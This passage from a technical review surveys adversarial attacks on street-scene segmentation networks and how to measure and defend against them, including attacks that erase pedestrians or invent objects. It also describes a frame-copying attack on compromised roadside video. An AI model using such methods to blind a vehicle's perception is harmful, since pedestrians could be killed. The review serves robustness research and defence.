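At a budget of 10, the network gave almost the same map for every photograph, although a person would still have recognised the streets in the attacked images. Part of the 91.0% would exist without any attack, because road fills the lower part of most Cityscapes images and buildings or sky fill the upper part. Even so, an attack like this causes both misses and phantoms, because the network omits the road users who are there and reports any that the target map contains.

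The pattern looked like a faint drawing of the target scene, with horizontal and vertical edges where the target had buildings and fences. When the researchers fed the pattern alone to the network, the output strongly resembled the target. They suggest that the attack exploits these networks' useful ability to recognise objects at low contrast, which could allow faint edges in the pattern to outweigh the much stronger edges in the photograph.

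The pattern that hid pedestrians changed more of the background than the per-image attack did. It preserved 86% of the background, which in the example image means changing the labels of about 73,000 pixels, the area of some sixty pedestrians. Metzen and colleagues thought a person inspecting the output would probably become suspicious. Lowering the weight ω preserved more of the background but hid less of the pedestrians. With ω = 0.99 the pattern hid 83% and preserved 91%, and without weighting it hid only 41% and preserved 96%.

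Some of the failures came from overfitting. On its training images, the pattern hid almost all pedestrian pixels at a budget of 10. To make it work better on new images, the researchers optimised a 512 by 512 pixel square and repeated it across the frame, which halved the number of values to fit. Smaller squares hid even more pedestrian pixels on new images but preserved less of the background. More training images also helped.

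Both patterns still worked against the same network, without adjustment, on images from CamVid, another driving dataset. The network's output matched the imposed scene on 78% of pixels, and the hiding pattern removed 84.5% of pedestrian pixels while preserving 79.6% of the background. So an attacker does not need images from the streets where the victim will drive.

The choice of network made a much bigger difference. When Metzen and colleagues added the scene pattern to images for PSPNet, a more accurate network of another design, the IoU between its output and the true labels fell from 75.8% to 8.8%. But the IoU with the attacker's target was only 9.5%, so the pattern ruined the output without producing the scene the attacker wanted. An attacker who has only a substitute network might therefore disrupt a car's segmentation, but could not count on removing the pedestrians and leaving a believable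 street.

### Dense Adversary Generation and Houdini

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, aimed to make as many labels wrong as possible. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation, treats every pixel as a small classification problem. For each image, it draws a random rule that assigns every class a wrong one, for example dog to train, and then lowers the sum

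L = Σ [ score of the correct class − score of the assigned wrong class ]

over all pixels that still have their correct label. Once a pixel has any wrong label, it drops out of the sum. This is a stricter version of the rule for ignoring pixels already won, and it also saves computation, because fewer pixels remain at each step. The attack stops when no correct pixel is left or after 200 steps. On a version of FCN it needed 54 steps on average.

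The test images came from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, so the results concern segmentation in general, not road scenes. On 736 images, the attack reduced that network's mIoU from 65.49% to 4.09%. The average change was less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the pattern, the mIoU barely fell, to 65.47%, so the damage depended on how the changes were arranged, not their size.

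These patterns transferred well only between similar networks. A network of the same design, trained on a somewhat larger set of images, fell from 67.09% to 16.36%. A newer segmentation network with the same underlying image classifier fell from 70.72% to 45.16%, and one built on a different classifier fell only from 76.11% to 73.98%. PSPNet's collapse was much greater than this last drop, but Metzen and colleagues used much larger changes. Dense Adversary Generation stops as soon as the labels are wrong on the source network, so its changes are barely large enough to fool that network and less likely to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues had found that larger changes also transferred better between digit classifiers.

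In this kind of attack, each wrong label is a miss for the correct class and a false detection for another. Xie and colleagues show a photograph of a dog in which the network found a train and a person. But in their main tests they did not target pixels labelled "background", so they did not try to put objects on empty ground. They did that only in a separate demonstration, in which an image with no content a person could recognise made the network label regions as airplane and bus.

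Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, went further towards inventing objects. Their starting point was that IoU is awkward to attack directly. It depends only on which label wins at each pixel, so a tiny change to the image usually leaves it exactly the same and the gradient is zero. They replaced it with a product:

P[ g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ ] · ℓ(ŷ, y)

Here *g* is the network's score for a complete map, *y* is the correct map, ŷ is the network's output map, and γ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The second factor, ℓ, is the error the attacker cares about, such as one minus the IoU. The first factor is the probability that the correct map's score minus the output map's score is less than γ. Unlike IoU, this probability changes smoothly with the scores, so the attack can follow its gradient. For a targeted attack, *y* is the map the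 attacker wants.

On Cityscapes images, an untargeted attack with this loss halved the mIoU of the Dilation10 network by changing pixel values by an average of 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack with the ordinary training loss needed an average change of 0.0037. The advantage disappeared when Cisse and colleagues ran targeted attacks to the end, and the average changes were 0.0392 and 0.0389.

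Cisse and colleagues also made the network output the map of a different Cityscapes scene and, in another case, a map shaped like a minion, a cartoon character. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals. These results show that an attacker can make a network output shapes unrelated to the scene, but they are single examples with no success rate given.

### Changing one place to alter another

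An attacker on the street can put a pattern on a wall more easily than on a passing pedestrian. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) tested whether changing only the wall is enough to make the network mislabel the pedestrian. They used two non-overlapping masks, one marking the pixels that the attacker may change and the other marking those whose labels should become wrong. The loss is lowest when the network predicts the target label inside the second mask and the original label everywhere else.

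The attacker could change only static parts of the image, such as roads and buildings, and tried to get all vehicles and people labeled as the nearest background. The researchers then also banned changes within a certain distance of any vehicle or person. They tested five networks on 150 Cityscapes images of 1024 by 512 pixels. The table shows the share of pixels that took the target label. The attack stopped once it reached 90%, so 90% is a ceiling set by the experiment.

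| Minimum distance in pixels | FCN | DRN | DANet | PSPNet | PSANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 86% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 2% | 22% | 81% | 73% | 71% |
| 100 | 0% | 3% | 43% | 60% | 65% |
| 150 | 0% | 1% | 10% | 23% | 47% |

The differences follow from how the networks use context. FCN labels a pixel from a limited area around it, so a distant change barely affects the label. PSPNet also pools features over large parts of the image, and PSANet connects every position with every other. The wider context helps them segment clean images, but it also lets a disturbance on a building change how they label a car.

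Nakka and Salzmann's figures fit the explanation based on context better than their own conclusion that more accurate networks are more sensitive to such attacks. DRN had a slightly lower clean mIoU than FCN (0.64 against 0.66) but was much easier to attack from 50 pixels away.

The attack can also work when only a small part of the image is changed. In one experiment, the attacker changed only the blocks of background that an algorithm had found to have the most influence on how the network labelled vehicles and people. With 5% of the permitted background, the attack gave 44% of the targeted pixels their target label on PSANet, but only 1% on FCN. In another experiment, the researchers computed a single patch for the centre of the frame from 100 images and tested it on 400 others. The patch covered 2.3% of the image and changed 60% of all labels on PSANet, 11% on PSPNet and 4% on FCN. It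 was clearly visible, altering pixel values by up to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 steps out of 255. It was also untargeted, so the researchers did not control which wrong labels appeared.

The choice of images probably favoured the attacker somewhat. Nakka and Salzmann used scenes where vehicles covered at least 8% of the picture, because they thought very small objects might give unrepresentative results. A distant pedestrian is therefore not the typical target in these figures.

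They also proposed detecting the attacks by comparing the network's internal features at each position with those typical of each class in clean images. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. When the attacker changed only a few selected blocks, the new method scored from 0.87 to 1.00 on four networks, while an older check that compares overlapping crops of the image scored from 0.50 to 0.59. None of the attacks in this comparison tried to evade the detector, and many classifier defences that had looked effective failed once someone designed an attack against them.

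### Attacks on moving video

Bär and colleagues applied the nearest-label method to ICNet, a fast network they considered suitable for cars. At a budget of 10, it removed the pedestrians from the segmentation map of one Cityscapes image and the cars from that of another, and left the rest of each map intact. This extends the result to a more practical network, but they give no success rate over a larger set of images.

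An attacker would find it hard to calculate a separate perturbation for every frame in time. ICNet takes at least 38 milliseconds to process a frame on the hardware tested, so a 12-step attack would take almost half a second even if computing the gradients took no time. A car at 50 km/h would travel more than six metres in that time.

Bär and colleagues therefore also tried a universal pattern made with Fast Feature Fool, a method that needs no images. It searches for a pattern that, as the network's only input, produces the strongest possible activity in all layers. When added to four street images, the pattern removed pedestrians and cars from the output, though the resulting maps did not look realistic.

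Bär and colleagues also tested two ways of cleaning the attacked images. Image quilting replaces each small piece of the picture with the most similar piece from a library of a million clean ones, and non-local means replaces each pixel with an average over pixels whose surroundings look alike. Together, the two methods recovered much of the original segmentation. But the attacks were not designed to withstand cleaning, and Bär and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have defeated similar defences by approximating gradients.

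*Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on roadside cameras that uses no gradients. It assumes that the attacker has broken into the computer that receives the video. The attack uses a detector to find each pedestrian, then looks for the most recent earlier frame in which no detected person overlapped the same area. It copies that piece of empty street over the pedestrian and blends the edges. The attacker needs no access to the victim's neural network, and retraining that network on attacked images could hardly help, because the pedestrian is no longer in the picture.

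The researchers tested the attack on 191 frames from an intersection in Clemson, South Carolina. With a YOLO detector, it removed 97.59% of person detections at the lower of two resolutions and cleared every detection from 94.48% of the attacked frames. At the higher resolution, those figures were 91.21% and 88.96%. With Faster R-CNN, it cleared fewer frames, between 70.55% and 74.69%, partly because that detector reported people where there were none. Pasting the same empty street over a false detection doesn't change the image, so the detector made the same false detection again.

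These rates exclude frames where the attack had no earlier view of the empty street. The attack would fail in the same way on someone who had been standing at the kerb since the recording began. Three existing programs for detecting manipulated images did little better than chance.

Processing took 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame on a data-centre graphics card, or about 6 to 14 frames a second. That is close to real time for a roadside warning system, but slower than the Cityscapes camera, which records 17 frames a second. The researchers took only one frame every two seconds from their daytime videos, so the results don't show whether the pasted background would flicker at full speed.

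The attack would be harder to carry out on a car's camera. The roadside camera never moves, so each pixel always shows the same piece of street. On a moving car, the attacker would have to shift and reshape the older background to fit the new viewpoint. Hasan and colleagues tested only object detectors, but a segmentation network given the same edited frames would also have no pedestrian to label.

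### Whether erasing or inventing is easier

These studies tested erasing objects far more thoroughly than inventing them. Fischer and colleagues and Metzen and colleagues measured erasing over the Cityscapes validation set, and Nakka and Salzmann measured it on 150 images with five networks. For inventing, Metzen and colleagues give success rates for the imposed street scene, while Cisse and colleagues and Xie and colleagues give individual demonstrations. None of the studies measured how often an attack can add one pedestrian to an empty stretch of road without changing anything else, although this kind of false pedestrian is the invented object most likely to make a car brake.

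The imbalance is partly due to convenience. When an attacker wants to erase a pedestrian, the nearest-label rule automatically produces a plausible target. To invent one, the attacker must choose the figure's position, its size at that distance and its shape. Once the target is set, the update is the same in both cases.

Metzen and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison between imposing a scene and hiding pedestrians, because they computed a pattern for each against the same network at the same budget. The pattern that imposed a scene scored 91.0% and the one that hid pedestrians scored 92%, but hiding was scored by an easier standard. A pedestrian pixel counts as hidden if it has any label except person, whereas a pixel in the imposed scene counts only if it has the one label the attacker chose.

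In experiments by Cisse and colleagues, targeted attacks run to completion needed an average change to the image about four times as large as untargeted attacks did (0.0392 compared with 0.0095). Controlling the output therefore seems to require a larger change than disrupting it. Inventing an object does not necessarily require a larger change than erasing one, however, because adding a phantom of 1,200 pixels requires no more label changes than removing a pedestrian of that size.

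Hiding figures is probably still somewhat easier than adding them. Rottmann and colleagues' comparison of decision rules showed that segmentation networks already tend to favour common classes such as road over rare ones such as person. This bias helps an attack that hides people and hinders one that adds them. Measuring how large the difference is, and whether it matters at a budget of 10, would require an experiment that adds and removes figures of the same size in the same places.

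All of these attacks depend on exact control of the digital image, a limit that Metzen and colleagues state. Even a universal pattern, which works without knowing the next frame, has to line up with the camera's pixels and cover the whole picture, including the sky. Someone with that much access to a car's video could also paste in old background, as Hasan and colleagues did, without computing a gradient.

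Nakka and Salzmann's attack is the closest to one that could be carried out from the roadside, because it changes only static surfaces. They suggest that a small sticker could make nearby road users disappear from the output. But their experiments changed stored pixel values in one fixed view of each scene, so they don't show whether a printed sticker would work.

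## How robust segmentation networks are under stronger attacks

Researchers usually measure a segmentation network's robustness by running an untargeted attack, rather than one that hides pedestrians, and reporting the mIoU that remains. This mIoU is a poor measure of robustness if the attack is weak. Several networks that kept a respectable mIoU under early attacks fell to almost zero under later ones.

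### Early tests with few steps

In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) compared eight network designs on Pascal VOC photographs and Cityscapes street scenes. They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method and repeated versions of it, at budgets from 0.25 to 32. They measured robustness as each network's IoU under attack divided by its IoU on clean images. Even the smallest budget caused errors in every network.

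On Pascal VOC, PSPNet scored highest on clean images, but DeepLab v2, which processes each image at several scales, had a higher IoU at every attack budget tested. ENet and ICNet, with 1.5 and 30.1 megabytes of parameters, were mostly about as vulnerable as Dilated-Net, which has 512.6 megabytes. Mądry and colleagues had found small classifiers hard to defend. This comparison doesn't show whether a small segmentation network could learn to resist attacks, because none of these segmentation networks was trained to do so.

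Street scenes seemed more vulnerable to a simple attack. After a single gradient step at a budget of 32, PSPNet kept 27.9% of its clean IoU on Pascal VOC but only 2.5% on Cityscapes. Arnab and colleagues suspected that this was because Cityscapes images vary less.

The repeated attacks took few steps, only ten at a budget of 8. Later work found that these attacks were inefficient, which could explain why the networks still scored high after ten steps. According to *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026), early work of this kind created a mistaken belief that segmentation networks are inherently more robust than classifiers. The belief was plausible because an attacker has to change hundreds of thousands of labels instead of one.

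### Why the average loss is a poor target

The early attacks raised the loss that networks minimise in training, the cross-entropy averaged over all *N* pixels:

J = (1/N) · Σ −log p

Here *p* is the probability that the network assigns to a pixel's correct class. If an attack lowers *p* from 0.01 to 0.001 at one pixel, the pixel's loss rises by 2.3, even though its label was already wrong. Lowering *p* from 0.6 to 0.4 at another pixel adds only 0.4 to the loss, although it may turn a correct label into a wrong one.

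The gradient has the same bias, so the attack focuses most on pixels that the network already mislabels. A pixel's loss changes with the raw score of the correct class at a rate of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives that class. The rate is 0.1 for a pixel that the network labels correctly with 90% confidence, and 0.99 for a pixel where the correct class has a probability of only 1%.

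An image might have 10,000 background pixels that are already misclassified, with *p* = 0.01, and 1,200 pedestrian pixels that are still classified correctly, with *p* = 0.9. The background pixels' weights then add up to 9,900 and the pedestrian pixels' weights to 120, or about 1% of the total.

Metzen and colleagues and Xie and colleagues had already excluded pixels that their attacks had won, but Arnab and colleagues used the plain average.

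### SegPGD, CosPGD and the SEA test suite

Gu and colleagues addressed the problem in 2022 with SegPGD, which gives correctly and incorrectly labelled pixels different weights. As Matyasko and colleagues describe it, the attack starts with only the correctly labelled pixels and gradually adds the others. CosPGD, from 2023, weights each pixel by the cosine similarity between its original output and its output under attack. With two classes, a pixel whose probabilities have not changed has a weight of 1, and one that has gone from 90% road and 10% person to the reverse has a weight of 0.22.

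Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, proposed three further losses. One of them, masked cross-entropy, drops every pixel that already has a wrong label. But a dropped pixel may return to the correct label, so the attack can go back and forth.

The balanced version of this loss aims at mIoU. A test set's mIoU depends on all its images together, so an attack on one image can't lower it directly. For each class, however,

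IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN)

and the right-hand side is the share of the class's real pixels that the network finds. Lowering that share forces the IoU down. The balanced loss therefore divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels its class has in the training images. If road has a hundred times as many pixels as person, one person pixel counts as much as a hundred road pixels. The bound leaves out FP, so this attack aims at misses and produces false objects only as a by-product.

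The third loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Between the network's output and the correct label it works out as

JS = ln 2 + ½ · [ p ln p − (1 + p) ln(1 + p) ]

This is 0 when *p* = 1 and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. Its gradient vanishes as *p* approaches 0, so the attack gives little weight to pixels that are already badly misclassified, without having to exclude them.

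Croce and colleagues combined the three attacks in a test suite called SEA, the segmentation counterpart to AutoAttack, which tests classifiers. Each attack runs for 300 steps, with 90 at twice the permitted budget, 90 at one and a half times, and 120 at the budget itself. The early steps find damaging changes that a search confined to the small budget may miss. For each image, SEA keeps the most damaging of the three results.

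The attacks differ more at larger budgets. One adversarially trained network had a clean mIoU of 75.2% on Pascal VOC. At a budget of 4, CosPGD, SegPGD and SEA left it between 64.8% and 65.6%. At a budget of 12, CosPGD left 26.4%, SegPGD 15.8% and SEA 5.5%. SEA runs three attacks and the others only one, but the balanced loss alone lowered mIoU to 6.7%, so the choice of loss explains most of the gap.

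SEA contains no black-box attack. Croce and colleagues warn that it may overrate a defence that obscures its gradients.

### TsallisPGD

Matyasko and colleagues wanted to choose which pixels an attack concentrates on. They replaced the cross-entropy with a family of losses that has one adjustable number, *q*:

L_q(p) = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

As *q* approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy. Its derivative is

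dL_q/dp = −p^(−q) = p^(1−q) · (−1/p)

and −1/*p* is the derivative of the cross-entropy. The new loss therefore multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by p^(1−q). At *q* = 0 the factor is *p*, and at *q* = −2 it is *p*³, which is tiny for a pixel that is already wrong.

The cross-entropy changes with the correct class's raw score at a rate of 1 − *p*, so the new rate is

g(p) = p^(1−q) · (1 − p)

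To find where this is largest, take the logarithm, (1 − q) ln p + ln(1 − p), and set its derivative to zero:

(1 − q)/p = 1/(1 − p), which gives p* = (1 − q)/(2 − q)

The attack pushes hardest on pixels with *p* = 0.5 when *q* = 0, and on those with *p* = 0.75 when *q* = −2. Matyasko and colleagues derive the same peaks from a lower bound on the gradient over all class scores. The peaks are approximate for the full gradient, because the other classes can split the remaining probability in different ways.

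The table compares the losses by this rate. The last column applies them to the example of 1,200 pedestrian pixels at *p* = 0.9 and 10,000 wrong background pixels at *p* = 0.01.

| Loss | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | Pedestrian's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (q = 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.034 | 0.137 | 0.023 | 15% |
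| Tsallis, q = 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 52% |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.000001 | over 99.9% |

Concentrating on confident pixels can make the attack weaker. On the Pascal VOC network above, the most damaging of six fixed values of *q* was 0.5 at a budget of 4, 0 at a budget of 8, and −1 or −2 at a budget of 12. An attack with a small budget probably can't change the predictions for confident pixels at all, so it does better to target doubtful ones. TsallisPGD therefore raises *q* steadily from −2 to 1 during its 300 steps, which shifts the peak from 0.75 down to 0.

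Matyasko and colleagues compared TsallisPGD with five single attacks in 21 combinations of dataset, network and budget. TsallisPGD had the best average rank and produced the lowest or joint-lowest mIoU in 13 of them. It was less effective on street scenes, where it did not give the lowest mIoU at any of the three budgets against an adversarially trained PSPNet on Cityscapes. It is also weaker than SEA, a suite of attacks. At a budget of 8, the Pascal VOC network kept an mIoU of 39.0% under TsallisPGD and 34.6% under SEA.

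All the recent attacks sharply reduce the accuracy of networks with ordinary training. PSPNet had a clean mIoU of 68.6% on Cityscapes. At a budget of 0.25, the plain cross-entropy attack reduced it to 12.9% and TsallisPGD to 5.6%. At a budget of 1, they reduced it to 1.0% and 0.0%. A stored 8-bit image can hold a change of one step, which nobody would see, but not a quarter of a step, so the results at 0.25 describe the network's mathematics more than any practical attack.

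### Adversarial training and its cost

Stronger attacks also showed that some defences had only seemed to work. DDC-AT, which Xu and colleagues published in 2021, trains on batches in which half the images are attacked and half are clean. Its networks lost little clean accuracy and seemed fairly robust. Croce and colleagues found that the mIoU of its Pascal VOC network fell from 76.0% on clean images to 0.1% at a budget of 2.

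Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, ran ten attacks on every image and kept the worst result. At a budget of 8, the DDC-AT version of PSPNet fell from 63.9% to 0.01% on Cityscapes. Their own PSPNet, trained on an equal mix of clean images and images attacked with SegPGD, fell from 59.7% to 0.01%.

Training only on attacked images produced some robustness. The SegPGD-trained PSPNet kept 20.3% mIoU under attack, but its clean mIoU was 31.2%, less than half the 66.3% achieved with ordinary training. A car using this network would segment scenes much less accurately even when it was not under attack.

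Croce and colleagues found a way to train robust segmentation networks with less computation. Developers normally take a segmentation network's backbone, the part that extracts features from the image, from a classifier trained on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues started from a classifier that had already undergone adversarial training, then trained the whole segmentation network on attacked images.

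After training with two attack steps per image and 50 passes through the Pascal VOC training set, a network with an ordinary backbone kept 0.1% at an attack budget of 4, while one with the robust backbone kept 60.8%. The ordinary backbone needed 300 passes to reach 59.6%. Two attack steps triple the computation for each pass, and five steps multiply it by six. The comparison leaves out the computation needed to train the robust classifier, but developers can download one.

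The losses that produced stronger attacks did not work better for training. A network in training has to correct the pixels it misclassifies, but the Jensen-Shannon loss gives those pixels little weight.

The table gives results for ordinary and adversarially trained networks. ADE20K is a harder collection of varied scenes with 150 classes.

| Dataset and network | Training | Budget | Clean mIoU | Attacked mIoU | Source |
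|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, PSPNet | Ordinary | 1 | 68.6% | 0.0% | Matyasko and colleagues |
| Cityscapes, PSPNet | DDC-AT | 1 | 64.7% | 2.1% | Matyasko and colleagues |
| Cityscapes, PSPNet | SegPGD, attacked images only | 8 | 31.2% | 20.3% | Halmosi and colleagues |
| Pascal VOC, UPerNet | Ordinary | 1 | 77.2% | 0.6% | Croce and colleagues |
| Pascal VOC, UPerNet | Robust backbone | 4 | 75.2% | 64.9% | Croce and colleagues |
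| Pascal VOC, UPerNet | Robust backbone | 8 | 75.2% | 34.6% | Croce and colleagues |
| ADE20K, UPerNet | Two attack steps, ordinary backbone | 1 | 36.4% | 0.0% | Croce and colleagues |
| ADE20K, UPerNet | Robust backbone | 4 | 31.7% | 17.2% | Croce and colleagues |
| ADE20K, UPerNet | Robust backbone | 8 | 31.7% | 4.9% | Croce and colleagues |

The best results come from Pascal VOC, whose photographs often show one or two large objects. The same method protects much less on ADE20K. Croce and colleagues did not test it on Cityscapes, so its effect on street scenes is unknown.

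*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer training method, EroSeg. Song and colleagues report better figures for street scenes, but from an easier test. EroSeg works in nearly the opposite order to TsallisPGD. It begins with correctly classified pixels whose confidence is below 0.8, which are easiest to flip, and raises this threshold at every step, to 0.91, 0.96 and 0.98. They argue that a network uses the surroundings to correct isolated errors, so an attack should spread outwards from the weak spots.

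DeepLabv3 trained on Cityscapes with EroSeg, using seven attack steps per image, had a clean mIoU of 50.9%, compared with 60.1% after ordinary training. Under 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8, its mIoU was 25.4%. Training with plain PGD gave lower scores on both measures, 46.7% clean and 21.9% under attack.

The 25.4% would probably fall under SEA, though it is unclear how far. In the same test, the network with ordinary training still scored 1.5%, although stronger attacks reduce such networks to zero at an eighth of the budget. Song and colleagues also report 15.9% for a PSPNet trained with three-step SegPGD, while the half-and-half SegPGD network of Halmosi and colleagues scored 0.01% after ten attacks. The two teams trained their networks somewhat differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that 20-step PGD overstates robustness.

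### Attacks computed on another network

All these scores assume an attacker who knows the network's parameters. A black-box attacker has to build the attack on another network and rely on it transferring to the target. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) reports that Gu and colleagues found attacks transfer less well between segmentation networks than between classifiers. Gu and colleagues tested PSPNet, DeepLabv3 and FCN with one-step and repeated gradient attacks.

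In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to improve transfer by hiding most of the scene from the substitute network. At each step, their attack divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a random rectangle in each and blacks out the rest. It computes gradients for five such versions and combines them. Because the substitute network can't rely on the whole scene, the pattern should depend less on how that particular network uses context.

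On Cityscapes, DeepLabV3+ had a clean mIoU of 64.1%. Attack patterns computed on FCN with a budget of 8 lowered it to 19.8% using plain PGD and to 3.5% using SegTrans. In a harder case, patterns computed on DeepLabV3+ were used against PSPNet. PGD lowered PSPNet's mIoU from 60.6% to 44.7%, and SegTrans lowered it to 12.3%. Results varied with the pair of networks, and in SegTrans's weakest Cityscapes pairing the attacked network still had an mIoU of 23.7%.

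Part of SegTrans's advantage may come from making larger changes. All the attacks had the same limit per pixel value, but SegTrans used nearly all of it. Song and colleagues report a signal-to-noise measure that corresponds to a typical change of about 7.5 steps for SegTrans and 3.2 for PGD. Larger changes can't fully explain the advantage, because EBAD, a slower method that combines several substitute networks, left DeepLabV3+ only about 10% with changes no larger than PGD's.

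These attacks were untargeted, so they leave open whether a pattern from a substitute could remove only the pedestrians.

### Detecting attacks from the network's uncertainty

A car could also try to notice that something is wrong with a frame and then rely on other sensors or slow down. Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, used the fact that attacked networks often become less sure of their labels. For each pixel they computed the entropy

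E = −(1/log C) · Σ p_c log p_c

where *C* is the number of classes and *p_c* the probability of class *c*. It is 0 when the network is certain and 1 when all classes are equally likely. With 19 classes, a pixel with 98% road and 2% person has an entropy of 0.03, and a pixel split evenly between the two has 0.24.

The simplest detector raises an alarm when the average entropy of a frame passes a threshold. Others use either 22 numbers per frame (three averaged measures of uncertainty and the mean probability of each class) or the whole entropy map. The researchers trained the supervised detectors on one weak attack and tested them on other attacks, since a defender can't know which attack to expect.

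Maag and colleagues report an average accuracy of 89.36% in detecting attacks, across the attacks and five networks they tested on Cityscapes. They chose the best threshold after seeing the results, so a car with a threshold fixed in advance would probably do worse. Attacks that removed one class, such as pedestrians, were fairly easy to detect on DeepLabv3+ even though they changed few pixels, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.80 and 1.00.

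The detectors did poorly against the iterative, untargeted gradient sign attack. The attack often made the network assign a few wrong classes to large areas with high confidence, so the entropy stayed low.

Maag and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the segmentation network but assumed that the detector stays secret, and they did not test an attack designed to evade it. An attacker who knew of the detector could add a penalty for high entropy to the loss. The gradient sign attack can produce confident wrong maps even without such a penalty. Halmosi and colleagues make the same objection to other detectors that compare several networks or tasks, because one input can mislead all of them at once.

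False alarms would also be a problem. One measure used by Maag and colleagues fixes the false alarm rate at 5% of clean images. At 17 frames a second, that would mean nearly one false alarm per second, so a car would have to wait for several suspicious frames before reacting.

### What mIoU hides

An mIoU of 20% under attack does not show whether the network misses the sky or a child. With 19 classes, a network could score about 21% by labelling four of them perfectly, such as road, building, vegetation and sky, and missing the other 15 entirely. The SegPGD-trained PSPNet of Halmosi and colleagues may be close to this. Under attack on Cityscapes, its mIoU was 20.3%, but it still labelled 69.8% of pixels correctly, which is hard to do without recognising most of the area covered by the large classes.

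Pascal VOC gives clearer evidence because its "background" class covers 74% of the pixels. Under attack, a PSPNet trained the same way labelled 46.2% of all pixels correctly but only 9.1% of object pixels, so its robustness was mainly on the background.

Attacks tend to erase small objects first, which the usual mIoU can hide. It adds up each class's pixels over all images before dividing. Halmosi and colleagues also calculated mIoU for each image separately and then averaged the results. If one image shows a bird of 50,000 pixels and another a bird of 1,000, and an attack erases only the small one, the bird IoU is 98% when the pixels are pooled and 50% when the images are averaged. At a budget of 8, the usual mIoU of one of Croce and colleagues' robust-backbone networks fell from 72.1% to 32.8%, and its image-by-image mIoU fell from 74.1% to 13.2%. In the examples shown, the attacks removed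 small birds completely and left much of a large one.

On Cityscapes, the image-by-image score for the SegPGD-trained PSPNet was slightly higher than the usual score, 22.7% against 20.3%. This doesn't show that the network segments distant pedestrians reliably under attack, because a large figure in the foreground can still outweigh a small one in the same image. These robustness tests don't report iIoU, which corrects for this.

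They don't count missed and invented objects separately either. Separate counts matter for a network that keeps an mIoU of 20% or 35%. At 0% they hardly matter, because the network has missed every real pedestrian and any pedestrian it reports is false. Applying the segment rule of Rottmann and colleagues to the same attacked images would give the numbers of people missed and invented, without running a new attack.

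Even those counts would come from attacks that try to change the labels across the whole image. An attacker who wants to hide one pedestrian can optimise the entire pattern to change the labels of just the pedestrian's 1,200 pixels. A network that keeps 64.9% of mIoU at a budget of 4 might still lose that pedestrian. To find out, researchers would have to run Metzen and colleagues' hiding attacks against an adversarially trained network.

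## What can be explained and guaranteed by proof

Tests with known attacks set only an upper limit on a network's robustness, while a proof can set a lower limit by ruling out every attack up to a certain size. Researchers have also used mathematics to explain why adversarial examples exist, though mostly for image classifiers rather than segmentation networks.

### Useful patterns that people do not notice

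In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples come from real patterns in the training images. A classifier trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns so faint that a tiny change to the image reverses them.

They define this for two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if

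E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

which means that the number tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this still holds after the attacker's worst allowed change:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on clean images but fails the second test.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random class for each CIFAR-10 training image, for example "cat" for a picture of a dog. They changed the image slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". Most of the new training set looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of the unmodified test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

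In a harder version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so all the dogs were labeled as cats. A network that learned the visible shapes would call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The trained network scored 43.7%, so the tiny changes to the images must have contained information that also applies to real cats.

This could explain why attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar images would learn similar faint patterns. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images.

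The theory doesn't cover every case. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer between networks and from which a network could not learn to classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that there can be other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that one cause is interference between features, which happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons. Calling the patterns incomprehensible to people also seems too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer had given to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they chose correctly much more often than they would have by chance.

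### When accuracy and robustness conflict

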